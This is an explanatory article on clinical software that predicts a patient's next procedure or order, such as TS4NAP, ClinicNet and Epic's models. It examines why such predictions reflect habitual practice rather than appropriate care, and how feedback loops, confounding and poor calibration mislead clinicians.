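# Overreliance and Miscalibration When Predictions of a Patient's Next Clinical Step Are Shown as Recommendations

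## Next-step predictions and where clinicians meet them

Some hospital software predicts what will be done next for a patient. It learns from the records of earlier patients and shows its highest-scoring predictions as a short ranked list. Suppose a sixty-year-old man is in hospital with a heart attack and has already had an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries that feed the heart. His doctor opens his record and sees five candidate next steps: a stent in one artery, stents in two arteries, bypass surgery, a balloon pump to support the heart, and a measurement of the pressures inside the heart. Nothing on the screen explains the order. The stent may come first because it would help this man most, or because doctors in that hospital usually put one in at this point. The doctor may have only a minute to decide how to interpret the list.

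Software of this kind is one branch of clinical decision support, which covers programs that help clinicians make decisions about individual patients. Much of the field is older and simpler, such as alerts that two drugs interact or reminders that a vaccination is due. The programs run inside the electronic health record, the database where a hospital keeps each patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and notes, and where doctors place their orders. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 80% of American hospitals have such records. It also describes order sets, a common way of suggesting orders without any prediction. A committee writes a template of the usual tests and drugs for a familiar situation, such as an admission for pneumonia, and the doctor chooses from it. Someone has to revise the template by hand whenever practice changes.

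Next-step prediction uses a model instead of the committee. The model estimates which clinical activity will come next in the patient's record, based on what doctors did for earlier patients. Part of the research comes from process mining, a field that uses the timestamps in an organisation's computer records to reconstruct how its work is actually done. Process miners call the task next-activity prediction.

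### From a patient's record to a prediction

Next-step predictions are based on an event log, a dataset of past cases in which each case is a time-ordered sequence of recorded activities. In a hospital, a case is usually one stay, and an activity can be anything with a name and a time, such as an angiogram, a dose of a drug or a transfer to intensive care. The log contains only what staff recorded. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) reconstructed the routes that COVID-19 patients took through the emergency room, ward and intensive care. Checks of vital signs dominated those routes, and documentation was inconsistent when patients moved from the emergency room into the hospital.

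Each past patient's record gives the program several training examples. If a patient had an angiogram, then a stent, then an ultrasound scan of the heart, the program can learn to predict the stent from the angiogram, and the ultrasound from the angiogram and stent. Thousands of stays give many partial histories like these, each with a known next step. For a patient still in hospital, the program treats the record so far as another partial history and estimates what will come next.

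Some programs estimate a patient's next step by counting how often each activity follows a given sequence of activities. Neural networks trained on such sequences now dominate the field. Kuhn, Grüger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Taxonomy Similarity for Next Activity Prediction in Patient Treatment*, look up similar past cases instead, partly because clinicians are reluctant to act on predictions that nobody can explain to them.

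### How TS4NAP finds its five candidates

TS4NAP (Taxonomy Similarity for Next Activity Prediction) searches the event log for past patients with diagnoses and procedures similar to the current patient's, and returns what doctors did next for those patients. It doesn't use a neural network, which makes it a good system to examine in detail.

The difficulty is in defining "similar". American hospitals code diagnoses in a classification called ICD-10-CM and inpatient procedures in ICD-10-PCS. Both are trees, with broad groups at the top, narrower categories below and single codes at the ends of the branches. To compare two codes, TS4NAP finds the narrowest category that contains both and measures how specific it is relative to the codes themselves. A category is specific when few codes lie beneath it and many levels lie above it. Identical codes score 1, and codes that share only the root of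 the tree score 0. Two codes for different types of heart attack, I21.4 and I21.09, score 0.85.

Diagnoses are listed by priority and procedures in chronological order, and the program also halves a pair's score for each place by which the two items' positions differ. Cardiogenic shock and "other shock" have a similarity score of 0.93, but if one is third on its list and the other fourth, the pair scores only about 0.47.

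The program then pairs items on the two patients' lists to maximize the total, and divides that total by the number of items on the current patient's list. It does this separately for diagnoses and procedures, then takes a weighted average in which the whole list of diagnoses counts as much as one procedure. The diagnoses therefore make up half of the result after one procedure, a quarter after three, and very little late in a long stay.

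Every past patient now has a similarity score with the man with the heart attack. If he has had two procedures, the program takes the third procedure of each of his closest matches. It merges duplicates, scores each candidate procedure by how similar the patients who had it are to him (the paper gives two versions of this rule), and returns up to five. A stent at the top of the list means roughly that patients whose codes closely resemble his had a stent as their third procedure.

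The program does not use age, sex, test results or notes, so a man of forty-five and a man of ninety with the same codes get the same list. Kuhn and colleagues name age and sex among the things to add. The program also goes by a step's position in the sequence and does not track what remains to be done. Suppose a past patient had an angiogram, a pressure measurement and a stent, in that order, and the current patient has had the angiogram and the stent. The program would predict the past patient's third step, which is the stent the current patient already has.

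### What the 74% measures

Kuhn and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a medical centre in Boston. They built a separate event log for each of the 36 main diagnosis categories with at least 500 stays, so that suggestions for sepsis patients would not be based on hip patients. The logs range from 512 stays (atherosclerosis) to 3,361 (sepsis). They removed one stay at a time, cut it at every possible point, and had the system suggest five next steps at each cut from all the other stays in the log.

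Across the 36 logs, the suggestions were on average 74% similar to what happened. Similarity ranged from 56% for complications of procedures to 97% for osteoarthritis of the knee, and was 79% for heart attacks.

The 74% measures how similar the best of five suggestions was to the real next step, so it does not mean that the program was right three times out of four. For each partial history, the researchers compared all five suggestions with the step that came next, using the same tree-based similarity as before, and kept only the best match. Suppose the real next step was a stent in one artery. The program ranks bypass surgery first and stents in two arteries fourth, and the fourth suggestion is the closest match, with a similarity of 0.9. The case scores 0.9, although the first suggestion was wrong and none of the five was exactly right. The results do not include how often the first suggestion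 was correct or how often the list contained the correct step.

The metric gives partial credit because procedure codes are so fine-grained that strict accuracy would count a near miss as just as wrong as an absurd prediction, and the experts whom Kuhn and colleagues consulted preferred graded credit. But the method and the metric use the same definition of similarity, and a coding tree may place two procedures close together when a surgeon would not.

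The comparison with a simpler version of the system is more informative. That version treats two codes as either identical or unrelated when it looks for similar patients, and it averages about 64% over the 36 logs. The trees therefore add about ten points, and the gain was statistically significant in 34 of the logs. They added almost nothing in the knee log, which has the best score of all (97.3% with the trees, 97.0% without). Knee patients nearly all follow the same path, so a doctor hardly needs the system's prediction for them. Their 1,029 stays contain only 90 distinct sequences, and a sequence averages about three events, one of which is an artificial marker for the end of treatment. Sepsis stays vary much more, with 2,402 distinct sequences in 3,361 stays, and the system scores 57% on them.

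The program is also weak on long histories. Average similarity was 67% with one event on record and 75% with two, but it fell to 49% with nine. From ten events on, the trees gave no significant advantage. Few patients have histories that long, and those histories vary widely, so the program has hardly any close matches to copy from.

The results are probably better than the program would achieve with live patients. The diagnoses in MIMIC-IV come from billing and carry no times, so Kuhn and colleagues placed them at the start of each stay. A complication that doctors discovered on the fifth day can therefore already be on the list when the program predicts the first procedure, although a doctor treating a live patient would not yet know about it.

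Kuhn and colleagues chose five suggestions after asking two domain experts how many activities they would consider if a decision support system proposed them. The experts answered three to five. The reasoning was that a single suggestion would limit the staff's choice and could bias their decisions. This is a sensible worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. But two interviews cannot settle whether five options bias doctors less than one does, and Kuhn and colleagues, who themselves warn of overreliance, did not test the list on doctors at work.

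### Other systems that suggest a next step

TS4NAP predicts coded procedures, which are a small part of what happens on a ward. Order recommenders cover more of a doctor's ordinary work, including tests and drugs. Wang and colleagues trained one, a neural network called ClinicNet, on Stanford hospital records from 57,624 patients treated between 2008 and 2014. Each time a new item appeared in a patient's record, the network estimated which of 1,639 possible orders a doctor would place within the next 24 hours. On occasions when doctors had used an order set, about 32% of the network's suggestions matched a real order, and the suggestions covered 47% of the orders placed. The hospital's own order sets covered about as much, 46%, but only 15% of their contents matched a real order.

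*One Score, Two Speeds* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the record-system maker Oracle Health, addresses a narrower problem. A hospital's catalogue may list the same drug or scan many times, with different doses, routes or imaging protocols. One model infers from the record what the doctor wants to order, and a search retrieves 20 catalogue entries. A second, smaller language model then ranks them. On 214 past cases, its first choice matched the order the clinician had signed 56% of the time, up from 45% when the model only scored each entry separately. Singh and colleagues describe this as agreement with the workflow, not as clinical correctness.

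The length of the list varies between projects, as do the reasons for it. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* judged its recommender on the top four suggestions because doctors place an average of four orders at a first visit in endocrinology, the specialty it was meant for. That average doesn't show how many suggestions a doctor can weigh properly.

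Generative models attempt the larger task of continuing the whole record, using a method borrowed from language models. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) defines the task as predicting the next clinical event from the patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Repeatedly adding the predicted event to the record and predicting again produces a simulated future.

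*EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy et al., 2025) does this hour by hour, again with MIMIC-IV. Its model takes in nearly everything the database holds on a stay, including radiology reports, drugs, laboratory values and bedside charting, written out as structured text. It generates the next hour's entries, adds them to the record, and repeats until discharge, death or a preset limit. The longest histories exceed 80,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. So the combined version of the model compresses the full history into a small set of summary tokens and keeps only the last 24 hours as text.

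Accuracy depends heavily on what is being predicted. In 24-hour simulations of ward patients, the combined version reached an F1 score of 0.83 for drugs but only 0.23 for laboratory tests. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model predicts more of the events that occur and fewer that don't.) Patients often continue to receive the same drug from one hour to the next, which may explain much of the gap. Deaths were even harder to predict. Among intensive-care patients, the simulations caught only 16% of deaths within 24 hours, though a version trained specifically to predict them caught 72%. In 22% of test cases, the model predicted that a patient would leave intensive care within three days, but the patient stayed longer.

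Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that such a model predicts the next *recorded* state, which reflects both the course of the illness and the hospital's habits of measuring and recording. If no blood test appears in the simulated future, the model predicts that nobody will record one, which does not mean that the patient's blood would be normal. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of this research, likewise describes the recorded future as "not purely biological".

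Epic, the largest American seller of electronic health records, has built a far bigger model. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. They called it Comet, and Epic now calls it Curiosity. The model simulates many possible futures for one patient, and if a stroke occurs in a tenth of them, the estimated risk of a stroke is 10%. It can also do next-step prediction for a whole visit at once, using the patient's history and the heading of the new visit to fill in the diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures that the visit will probably contain. Waxler and colleagues leave for future work the question of what would happen if the doctor chose a different treatment.

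Doctors can ask a language-model assistant about a patient in ordinary language, and it replies with advice on management, often after looking up passages in guidelines or journals. One example is Ask Eolas, an assistant for prescribing antibiotics. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)* describes a test in which 45 health professionals, in three groups of fifteen, worked through simulated cases of rising difficulty. An assistant that draws on guidelines does not count what happened to similar patients, so its first suggestion is not a forecast of what colleagues would do. The suggestion and such a forecast can still look much alike on the screen, where each may appear at the top of a short list of options.

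### What is in clinical use in 2026

Most of these systems exist only in research. The results for TS4NAP, ClinicNet and EHR2Path come from stored records. Pellegrini and colleagues write that their results do not establish clinical usefulness, and that a hospital would have to validate such a model on its own data before using it. The Oracle Health ranker is closer to clinical use, since its test cases came from a working order-entry system, but according to Singh and colleagues none of its output in the evaluation affected care.

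Twenty health care organizations were working to validate Epic's Curiosity model in August 2026, and Epic planned to release it as part of its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic promises a case-by-case evaluation before the model enters daily use.

Some doctors already have a tool similar to TS4NAP on their screens. Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient also searches for similar past patients, using Cosmos, the company's pooled database of de-identified records. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced it as a pilot that would begin with high blood pressure, and Fierce Healthcare reported that it was live at nearly 60 organizations by August 2026. Epic says it shows how similar patients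 responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. TS4NAP doesn't include treatment results, so it gives a stent that went badly as much weight as one that went well.

Clinicians also have access to language-model assistants, mostly outside the patient record. CAP Today reported in November 2025 that the reference work UpToDate was a click away on most clinicians' desktops, as the AI search tool OpenEvidence increasingly was. Neither had any meaningful integration with the record, so a doctor who wanted to know the best treatment for high blood pressure had to leave the chart and search. In survey data from 2024, however, 31.5% of American hospitals reported already having some form of generative AI inside the record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. That figure covers every use, so it doesn't show how many of those hospitals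 let the software suggest treatment.

### Planning beds and guiding treatment

Kuhn and colleagues see uses for next-step predictions in both hospital planning and treatment. Procedures take up rooms, devices, supplies and specialists' time, so a hospital that can predict tomorrow's procedures can plan its beds, equipment and staff. They suggest that the same predictions could also inform physicians' decisions about treatment. Epic (2026) also intends Curiosity for both purposes, listing uses that range from personalized care to hospital resource planning. The 78 tasks on which Waxler and colleagues tested the model include hospital operations, diagnosis and prognosis.

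The bed manager needs forecasts that come true. She wants to know how many of the forty patients on the cardiac wards will go to the catheter laboratory tomorrow, whether or not they should. Errors also partly cancel in her count, since a patient who goes unexpectedly offsets one who unexpectedly stays on the ward. The doctor of the man with the heart attack is deciding for a single patient, so no other patient's outcome can offset an error. Even a correct forecast of what colleagues would do is only indirect evidence about what he should do. A model may well be good enough for planning beds long before anyone has shown that it is fit to guide treatment.

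Using predictions for planning also carries risks. Kuhn and colleagues warn that a model used for operations may inherit past biases, fit one hospital's routines too closely, or do worse when the mix of patients changes. Even *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining*, which is written for managers, leaves forecasts for capacity planning to future work. A planning forecast can also affect treatment. For example, if the catheter laboratory has reserved a slot for the man because the software predicted a stent, a doctor who would rather wait has to cancel the booking.

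## What is usually done next and what should be done next

A doctor who treats the stent at the top of the list as advice is relying on an argument. Few doctors would stop to spell it out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Patients similar to this man had a stent next.
2. Those patients received appropriate care.
3. This man resembles them in every way that matters to the choice.
4. So a stent is advisable for him.

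A next-step prediction is evidence only of what was done next for similar patients. The doctor needs other evidence to decide what should be done next for this patient. A high accuracy score doesn't help, because it measures how well the software predicts what doctors do. Even as evidence about similar patients, the prediction is weaker than it appears.

### Waiting leaves few traces

A decision to wait often leaves no entry in an event log. Kuhn and colleagues built TS4NAP's logs only from stays with at least one procedure. Suppose 100 patients come in with a little fluid around one lung, and doctors drain it in 30 of them and watch the other 70. If those 70 have no other procedure, the log contains only the 30, and doctors appear to drain the fluid in every such patient.

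The man with the heart attack has already had an angiogram, so patients like him appear in the log even if their doctors did nothing more. Their histories end with the artificial marker for the end of treatment, which TS4NAP can predict. But that marker means that no procedure followed in the rest of the stay, which is different from watching him overnight and deciding in the morning. The program also ignores the time between steps. It treats a patient who had a stent within the hour the same as one whose doctor chose to observe for three days first, because both had a stent next.

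Order recommenders have the same gap. All 1,639 of ClinicNet's candidates are items to order, so its list can never include ordering nothing.

### Common care and appropriate care

Many of the earlier patients probably received appropriate care, but there is good reason to doubt that most care was appropriate. According to Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026), doctors in nearly every field of medicine have differed widely for more than fifty years in how they treat the same illness. When two doctors would treat the same patient differently and the difference matters, at least one of them is wrong. A model trained on both doctors' decisions will rank the more common choice first.

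Overtesting is a good example, because an unnecessary blood test rarely causes enough trouble for anyone to notice. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* includes a survey that shows how this affects a ranked list. The researchers had trained their recommender on children whom doctors referred to the endocrinology clinic at Stanford Children's Health. They then asked the clinic's own endocrinologists, 12 of whom replied, which of its suggestions were appropriate for a first workup. For a child referred for obesity, the list looked like this:

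| Suggested test, in ranked order | Past patients with obesity who had it | Endocrinologists who called it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin A1c (average blood sugar) | 40% | 100% |
| Thyroid stimulating hormone | 28% | 75% |
| Free thyroxine (a thyroid hormone) | 26% | 42% |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | 26% | 92% |
| Lipid panel (cholesterol and other fats) | 25% | 100% |
| Vitamin D | 21% | 42% |

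Free thyroxine ranks above the lipid panel, although fewer than half of the endocrinologists approved of it and all of them approved of the lipid panel. The clinic seems to order free thyroxine out of habit. It measured free thyroxine in 57% of all its new patients, so the test ranks high even for children with obesity, who had it less often than the rest. The researchers found guideline support for the blood sugar, metabolic and lipid tests, but list none for the two thyroid tests.

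Some children had probably had a lipid panel before they arrived, so the specialist had no need to repeat it. This may explain the test's low rank. If so, the 25% reflects how often the test still had to be done, and a family doctor who reads it as a measure of the test's value will undervalue the test.

Records of past care also include cases where doctors didn't give a treatment they should have. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens, because it used physician chart review, which most projects skip. Physicians read the charts of about 4,000 patients at four American health systems whom an early-warning score had flagged as high-risk. They judged that 2,480 had really deteriorated and noted which treatments would have been lifesaving for each, whether or not the patient received them. At the hospital held out for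 testing, they judged that 231 patients needed a fluid bolus, a rapid infusion into a vein. According to the hospital's records, 46 of those patients never received one. A model trained on orders would have learned that giving no bolus was correct for those 46 patients.

The researchers instead trained their models on the reviewers' judgments for the ten most common treatments. Without such a review, they write, models "can only learn to mimic the status quo". They also kept past treatments out of the models' inputs so that current practice would not shape the predictions. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needed a treatment above a random patient who didn't (guessing scores 0.5). The average AUROC was 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart's rhythm and 0.66 for anticoagulants, which reduce clotting.

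The proposal to pair these models with early-warning scores, so that a warning arrives with suggested treatments, therefore has a firmer basis than a list of past orders would have, but that basis is incomplete. The reviewers could see what happened after the warning, including the treating doctors' notes on why they chose a drug and whether it worked, so their judgments are probably biased towards what those doctors did. The study also gives no evidence that patients do better when doctors see the suggestions, as its researchers acknowledge.

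Chart review is also slow. Wang and colleagues concede that the decisions ClinicNet learned from are "not a true gold standard", since physicians make mistakes, but they consider expert vetting largely infeasible for a dataset of 35 million entries.

### What the codes leave out

Suppose the earlier patients all received excellent care. The stent may still be wrong for this man if he differs from them in some way the software can't detect.

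The simplest case is a missing contraindication, a fact about a patient that rules a treatment out. Say the patient had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month, which another hospital treated. A stent would commit him to months of drugs that hinder clotting, which could make the ulcer bleed again. His doctor can find out about the ulcer by asking him. TS4NAP has only this hospital's codes, and it keeps only the main diagnosis and the next nine by priority, so even a coded bleeding disorder is dropped if it is eleventh on the list. The program uses the codes it keeps only to measure how similar he is to other patients, and it has no rule that would remove the stent from its suggestions because of an ulcer.

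Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that the record may not contain. Imagine 200 men with the same codes as this patient, who have all had an angiogram. The images show one narrowed artery in 120 of them, who get a stent, and severe disease in several arteries in the other 80, who get bypass surgery. Every man gets the right treatment. But if the codes don't distinguish the two groups, TS4NAP will rank the stent first for all 200, including the 80 who need surgery. Better doctors or more data of the same kind would not fix this.

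Hidden reasons also distort any comparison of how patients fared. Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for giving a treatment (its indication) also affects the patient's prognosis. Doctors tend to give the most aggressive treatments to the sickest patients, so those treatments can look harmful even when they help.

Sometimes the record contains traces of a decision a doctor has already made. The model inputs in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* included a routine clotting test, and heparin, an anticoagulant, changes the result of that test. A model can therefore "predict" that a patient needs an anticoagulant by detecting that the patient is already on one. The average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when the researchers looked only at patients who had not recently received an anticoagulant, for whom a suggestion to start one would be new information.

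### From "predict" to "recommend" in print

Published descriptions of these systems often present predictions as advice without justifying this. Kuhn and colleagues describe next-activity prediction as a method that uses patient data to "recommend the most appropriate next treatment step". Their method, TS4NAP, is scored on how well its predictions match what doctors did, and nothing in it measures whether a step was appropriate.

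Their discussion section is much more careful. They warn that predictions from coded histories may miss patient-specific contraindications, hidden confounding, or a quickly changing situation. They ask for clinician oversight and local validation, so that predictions serve "as a recommendation rather than binding directives".

That warning is sound, but it addresses only the mistake of reading a prediction as a directive, and reading it as a recommendation is also a mistake. A doctor is free to refuse a recommendation, but like a directive, it implies that the action is advisable for this patient. A next-step prediction does not imply this. A doctor who is free to reject the stent may still believe that the software has compared it with the alternatives.

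Other papers also confuse what is usually done with what should be done, though to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues measure precision, the share of suggested orders that doctors went on to place. They then describe the extra items in an imprecise list as "not indicated" for the patient, although the measure shows only that doctors didn't order them. The referral recommender paper says that the software anticipates patients' "needs", but it anticipates specialists' orders. None of this is dishonest, and each paper states the limitation somewhere, but a hospital manager who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the software gives treatment advice.

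### The case for trusting pooled practice

A reasonable case can be made for using common practice as advice. A doctor's order reflects training, guidelines, and an examination of the patient, which may reveal things nobody recorded. Pooling thousands of orders cancels out one doctor's lapse or gap in knowledge. A junior doctor covering an unfamiliar specialty at night might do better with the usual choice than with a guess. A model can also learn new practices from the records, without a committee having to rewrite order sets by hand.

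The endocrinology survey gives this defence some support, because frequency closely matched expert judgment for a child with a high level of thyroid stimulating hormone, which suggests an underactive thyroid. At least 92% of the endocrinologists approved of each of the top four suggestions. None approved of the two lowest, vitamin D and cortisol, which were tests that fewer than one in ten such patients had.

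I'd not expect every specialty to look like that.

Pooling removes the errors of individual doctors but keeps the ones they share, such as ordering thyroid tests for obesity. The endocrinologists in the survey worked at the clinic whose orders were used to train the recommender, so their approval may partly reflect the same habits. They judged each list from the reason for referral alone, so they could assess whether a suggestion suited the condition but not whether it suited a particular child.

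Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020), in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, watched doctors use a recommender. OrderRex finds orders that tend to occur together in the records of more than 74,000 Stanford inpatients, much as a shopping site finds products that people buy together. Between October 2018 and December 2019, 43 physicians each treated five simulated patients in a mock-up of the hospital's record system. The patients had an unstable heart rhythm, fever after chemotherapy, bleeding from veins in the gullet, bacterial meningitis, and a blood clot in the lung. Each physician had OrderRex's suggestions for three of the five cases, chosen at random, and could ignore them and search for orders as usual.

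The physicians used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases that included them (98%). A panel of four doctors scored each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with the suggestions, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval, 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher). With the suggestions, physicians placed a median of 16 orders per case instead of 15. They clicked less but did not finish significantly faster.

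So doctors will readily use such a list, and in familiar emergencies it did not visibly worsen their orders. This is useful to know, and the panel's scores are a better standard than agreement with past orders. (The panel had also written the cases, and its members agreed only moderately before they discussed their scores.)

The 98% is much weaker evidence than it seems. A case counted if the physician took even one suggestion, which could have been a routine blood count. A physician who has already decided on a blood count will naturally click on it in a list instead of typing its name. The 98% therefore can't show whether the list saved some typing or reminded doctors of something they had forgotten, or whether they followed it without thinking.

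The trial also gave the physicians few chances to go wrong. The panel rated none of the orders it scored for the chemotherapy patient as harmful, and only one of those for the patient with the clot. In the heart-rhythm case, drugs that slow the heart would have made the patient worse, but all of the physicians ordered the electric shock that the patient needed. The researchers planted no bad suggestions. A physician who accepted every suggestion on sight could therefore have scored nearly as well as one who weighed each of them. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that a recommender may lead doctors towards practices that are "common, but not necessarily good".

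### When predictions become training data

Once doctors start to follow a list, their orders go into the record, and the next version of the model is trained on them. Suppose that 55% of doctors choose treatment A and 45% choose B, and that nobody knows which is better. The model lists A first. If three in ten of the doctors who would have chosen B now switch, A's share rises to about 69%. If the model is retrained and three in ten of the remaining B doctors switch, it reaches 78%. The model now predicts doctors' choices much more accurately, and A looks more like settled practice, although nobody has learned anything about whether it works. If B is better, that also becomes harder to discover, because fewer patients receive it.

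A next-step prediction can come true because the doctor follows it. Most research on self-fulfilling predictions in medicine concerns predictions of a patient's outcome, which can also bring themselves about. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma. A test predicts a poor outcome, doctors withdraw life support because of it, and the patient dies. If the prediction was wrong, nobody will ever know. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can fulfil itself without changing the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway dies because treatment stopped, and doctors still cannot learn what would have happened had it continued.

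Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, show how retraining can reinforce such a prediction. Their hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The hospital retrains the model on those deaths, and it now predicts 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't learn this from its own data because it doesn't give them ECMO.

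*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that routine monitoring can miss this. In its example, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer decides to spare those with the worst predicted survival, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

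In an invented example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the fast group would survive that long. The model learns the 60% and 40% survival rates, the hospital stops treating the fast group, and 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes it easier to separate survivors from non-survivors.

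A rising score doesn't prove harm either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then began treating the slow group, the score would also rise, but because more people survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy is the wrong measure to monitor. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would at least reveal a change here, since the model still gives the fast group a 40% chance of survival when only 20% survive. But they also prove that, in their setting, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start using it has changed nothing and is therefore useless for decisions.

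A prediction can also prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, which prevent the fall, so the model appears to have raised a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was helping to save lives.

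*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as a partial remedy, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A hospital could do the same with next-step predictions, but it would have to record which predictions each doctor saw before placing an order. It would also have less data to learn from, and there would be fewer uninfluenced decisions as more doctors used the software.

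### Comparing action A with action B

The heart attack patient's doctor needs to know how the patient would fare with a stent compared with bypass surgery. A next-step model estimates the probability that doctors will give him a stent, and an ordinary risk model estimates the probability that he will survive given whatever treatment patients like him usually get, so neither compares the two treatments.

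Monnerat's *The Next Phase of Clinical AI Will Shift from Predictive to Navigational* summarises a 2026 article in *The Lancet* by Girish Nadkarni and colleagues. They call for "navigational AI", software that compares how a patient's outcome would change under action A versus action B. One reason they give is the record of models that only predict. At a common setting, only 2.4% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model were correct. Even when an alert is correct, the doctor still has to work out what to do.

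Balcarcel and colleagues describe a version of this approach called prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates the patient's outcome under one specified treatment and then under another. Extending TS4NAP to do this would take more than looking up similar patients and adding a column for how they fared, because of confounding by indication.

Suppose a balloon pump cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among very sick heart patients and makes no difference to stable ones, of whom 10% die either way. Doctors see 100 patients of each kind and give the pump to 80 of the very sick and 10 of the stable. Then 33 of the 90 patients with a pump die (37%), and so do 19 of the 110 without one (17%). The raw comparison makes the pump appear to double the risk of death, even though it saves lives.

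If the record shows who was very sick, a statistician can correct for this. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who were less likely to get the treatment they got. One in five very sick patients went without a pump, so each of them counts five times. Each stable patient who got a pump counts ten times. The weighted death rates are 25% with the pump and 30% without, which are the correct rates for this mix of patients.

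The repair depends on two assumptions. First, some patients of each kind must have had each treatment. If every very sick patient got a pump, there would be no very sick patients without one to compare them with. Second, the record must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the doctors judged who was very sick from grey, clammy skin and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong, and the error will not be detectable from the data. A tool such as Epic's Best Care Choices, which shows how similar patients responded to each treatment, can have the same error unless it adjusts for the reasons behind each choice.

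Randomized trials avoid the problem because patients are assigned to treatments at random, so the doctor's unrecorded reasons don't affect who gets which treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues would ideally train these models on trial data. They also propose testing the finished software by randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use it or not, then comparing patient outcomes. Such a trial can take several years from planning to publication, and by then practice may have changed so much that the model needs to be recalibrated and tested again.

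## Why a rank or score does not say when to act

Even if a model estimated the right quantity, the chance that this man would benefit from a stent, his doctor would still have to decide how high that chance must be to justify placing one. Doctors start antibiotics for meningitis on a modest suspicion, because a day's delay can kill and a few doses rarely do much harm, but they want to be nearly certain before they remove part of a lung. A ranked list does not show this difference. Kuhn and colleagues concede that TS4NAP's rankings "are not calibrated for action thresholds", and they say this creates a risk of overreliance.

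### Discrimination, calibration and usefulness

A score discriminates well if patients who go on to have an event tend to score higher than patients who don't. AUROC measures this and nothing else. A score is well calibrated if, for every value p that the model can give,

P(event | the model states p) = p

so that 30% of the patients given a 30% chance have the event. A score is useful at a threshold if acting on it there works out better for patients than simple alternatives, such as treating everyone or treating no one. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.

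A hypothetical program estimates the chance that each of 1,000 patients will get a stent next. It gives 600 of them a 10% chance and the other 400 a 60% chance. Of the first group, 30 (5%) get a stent, as do 180 (45%) of the second. The program separates the two groups well but overstates the chance in both.

Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, a guide for teams that build medical AI, list the usual ways to measure such errors. One is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its share of the patients:

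ECE = Σ (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

The gap is 5 percentage points for 600 patients and 15 points for 400, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a stent and 0 for no stent. Lower scores are better. The program scores 0.138, and it would have scored 0.128 if it had stated the correct 5% and 45%.

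Because 21% of these patients get a stent, a program that instead gave every patient a 21% chance would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't distinguish one patient from another. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.166. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so a hospital that sees only this number can't tell which problem the program has.

For models with many possible next steps, researchers often compute the ECE on each patient's top prediction alone. A model can have a low ECE by this measure while its probabilities for the fourth and fifth items on the list are badly wrong.

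### Why an ordering cannot supply a threshold

Suppose someone squares every probability that the stent program gives. The 60% becomes 36% and the 10% becomes 1%, but the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Any other strictly increasing transformation would also leave the AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order.

A ranking alone can't be used to set a threshold for acting. Suppose two programs rank the same three treatments in the same order, so that a screen showing only the order looks the same for both. One program gives the treatments 90%, 60% and 30%, and the other gives them 9%, 6% and 3%. If each treatment is worthwhile above 20%, a doctor who believes the first program should give all three, while a doctor who believes the second should give none.

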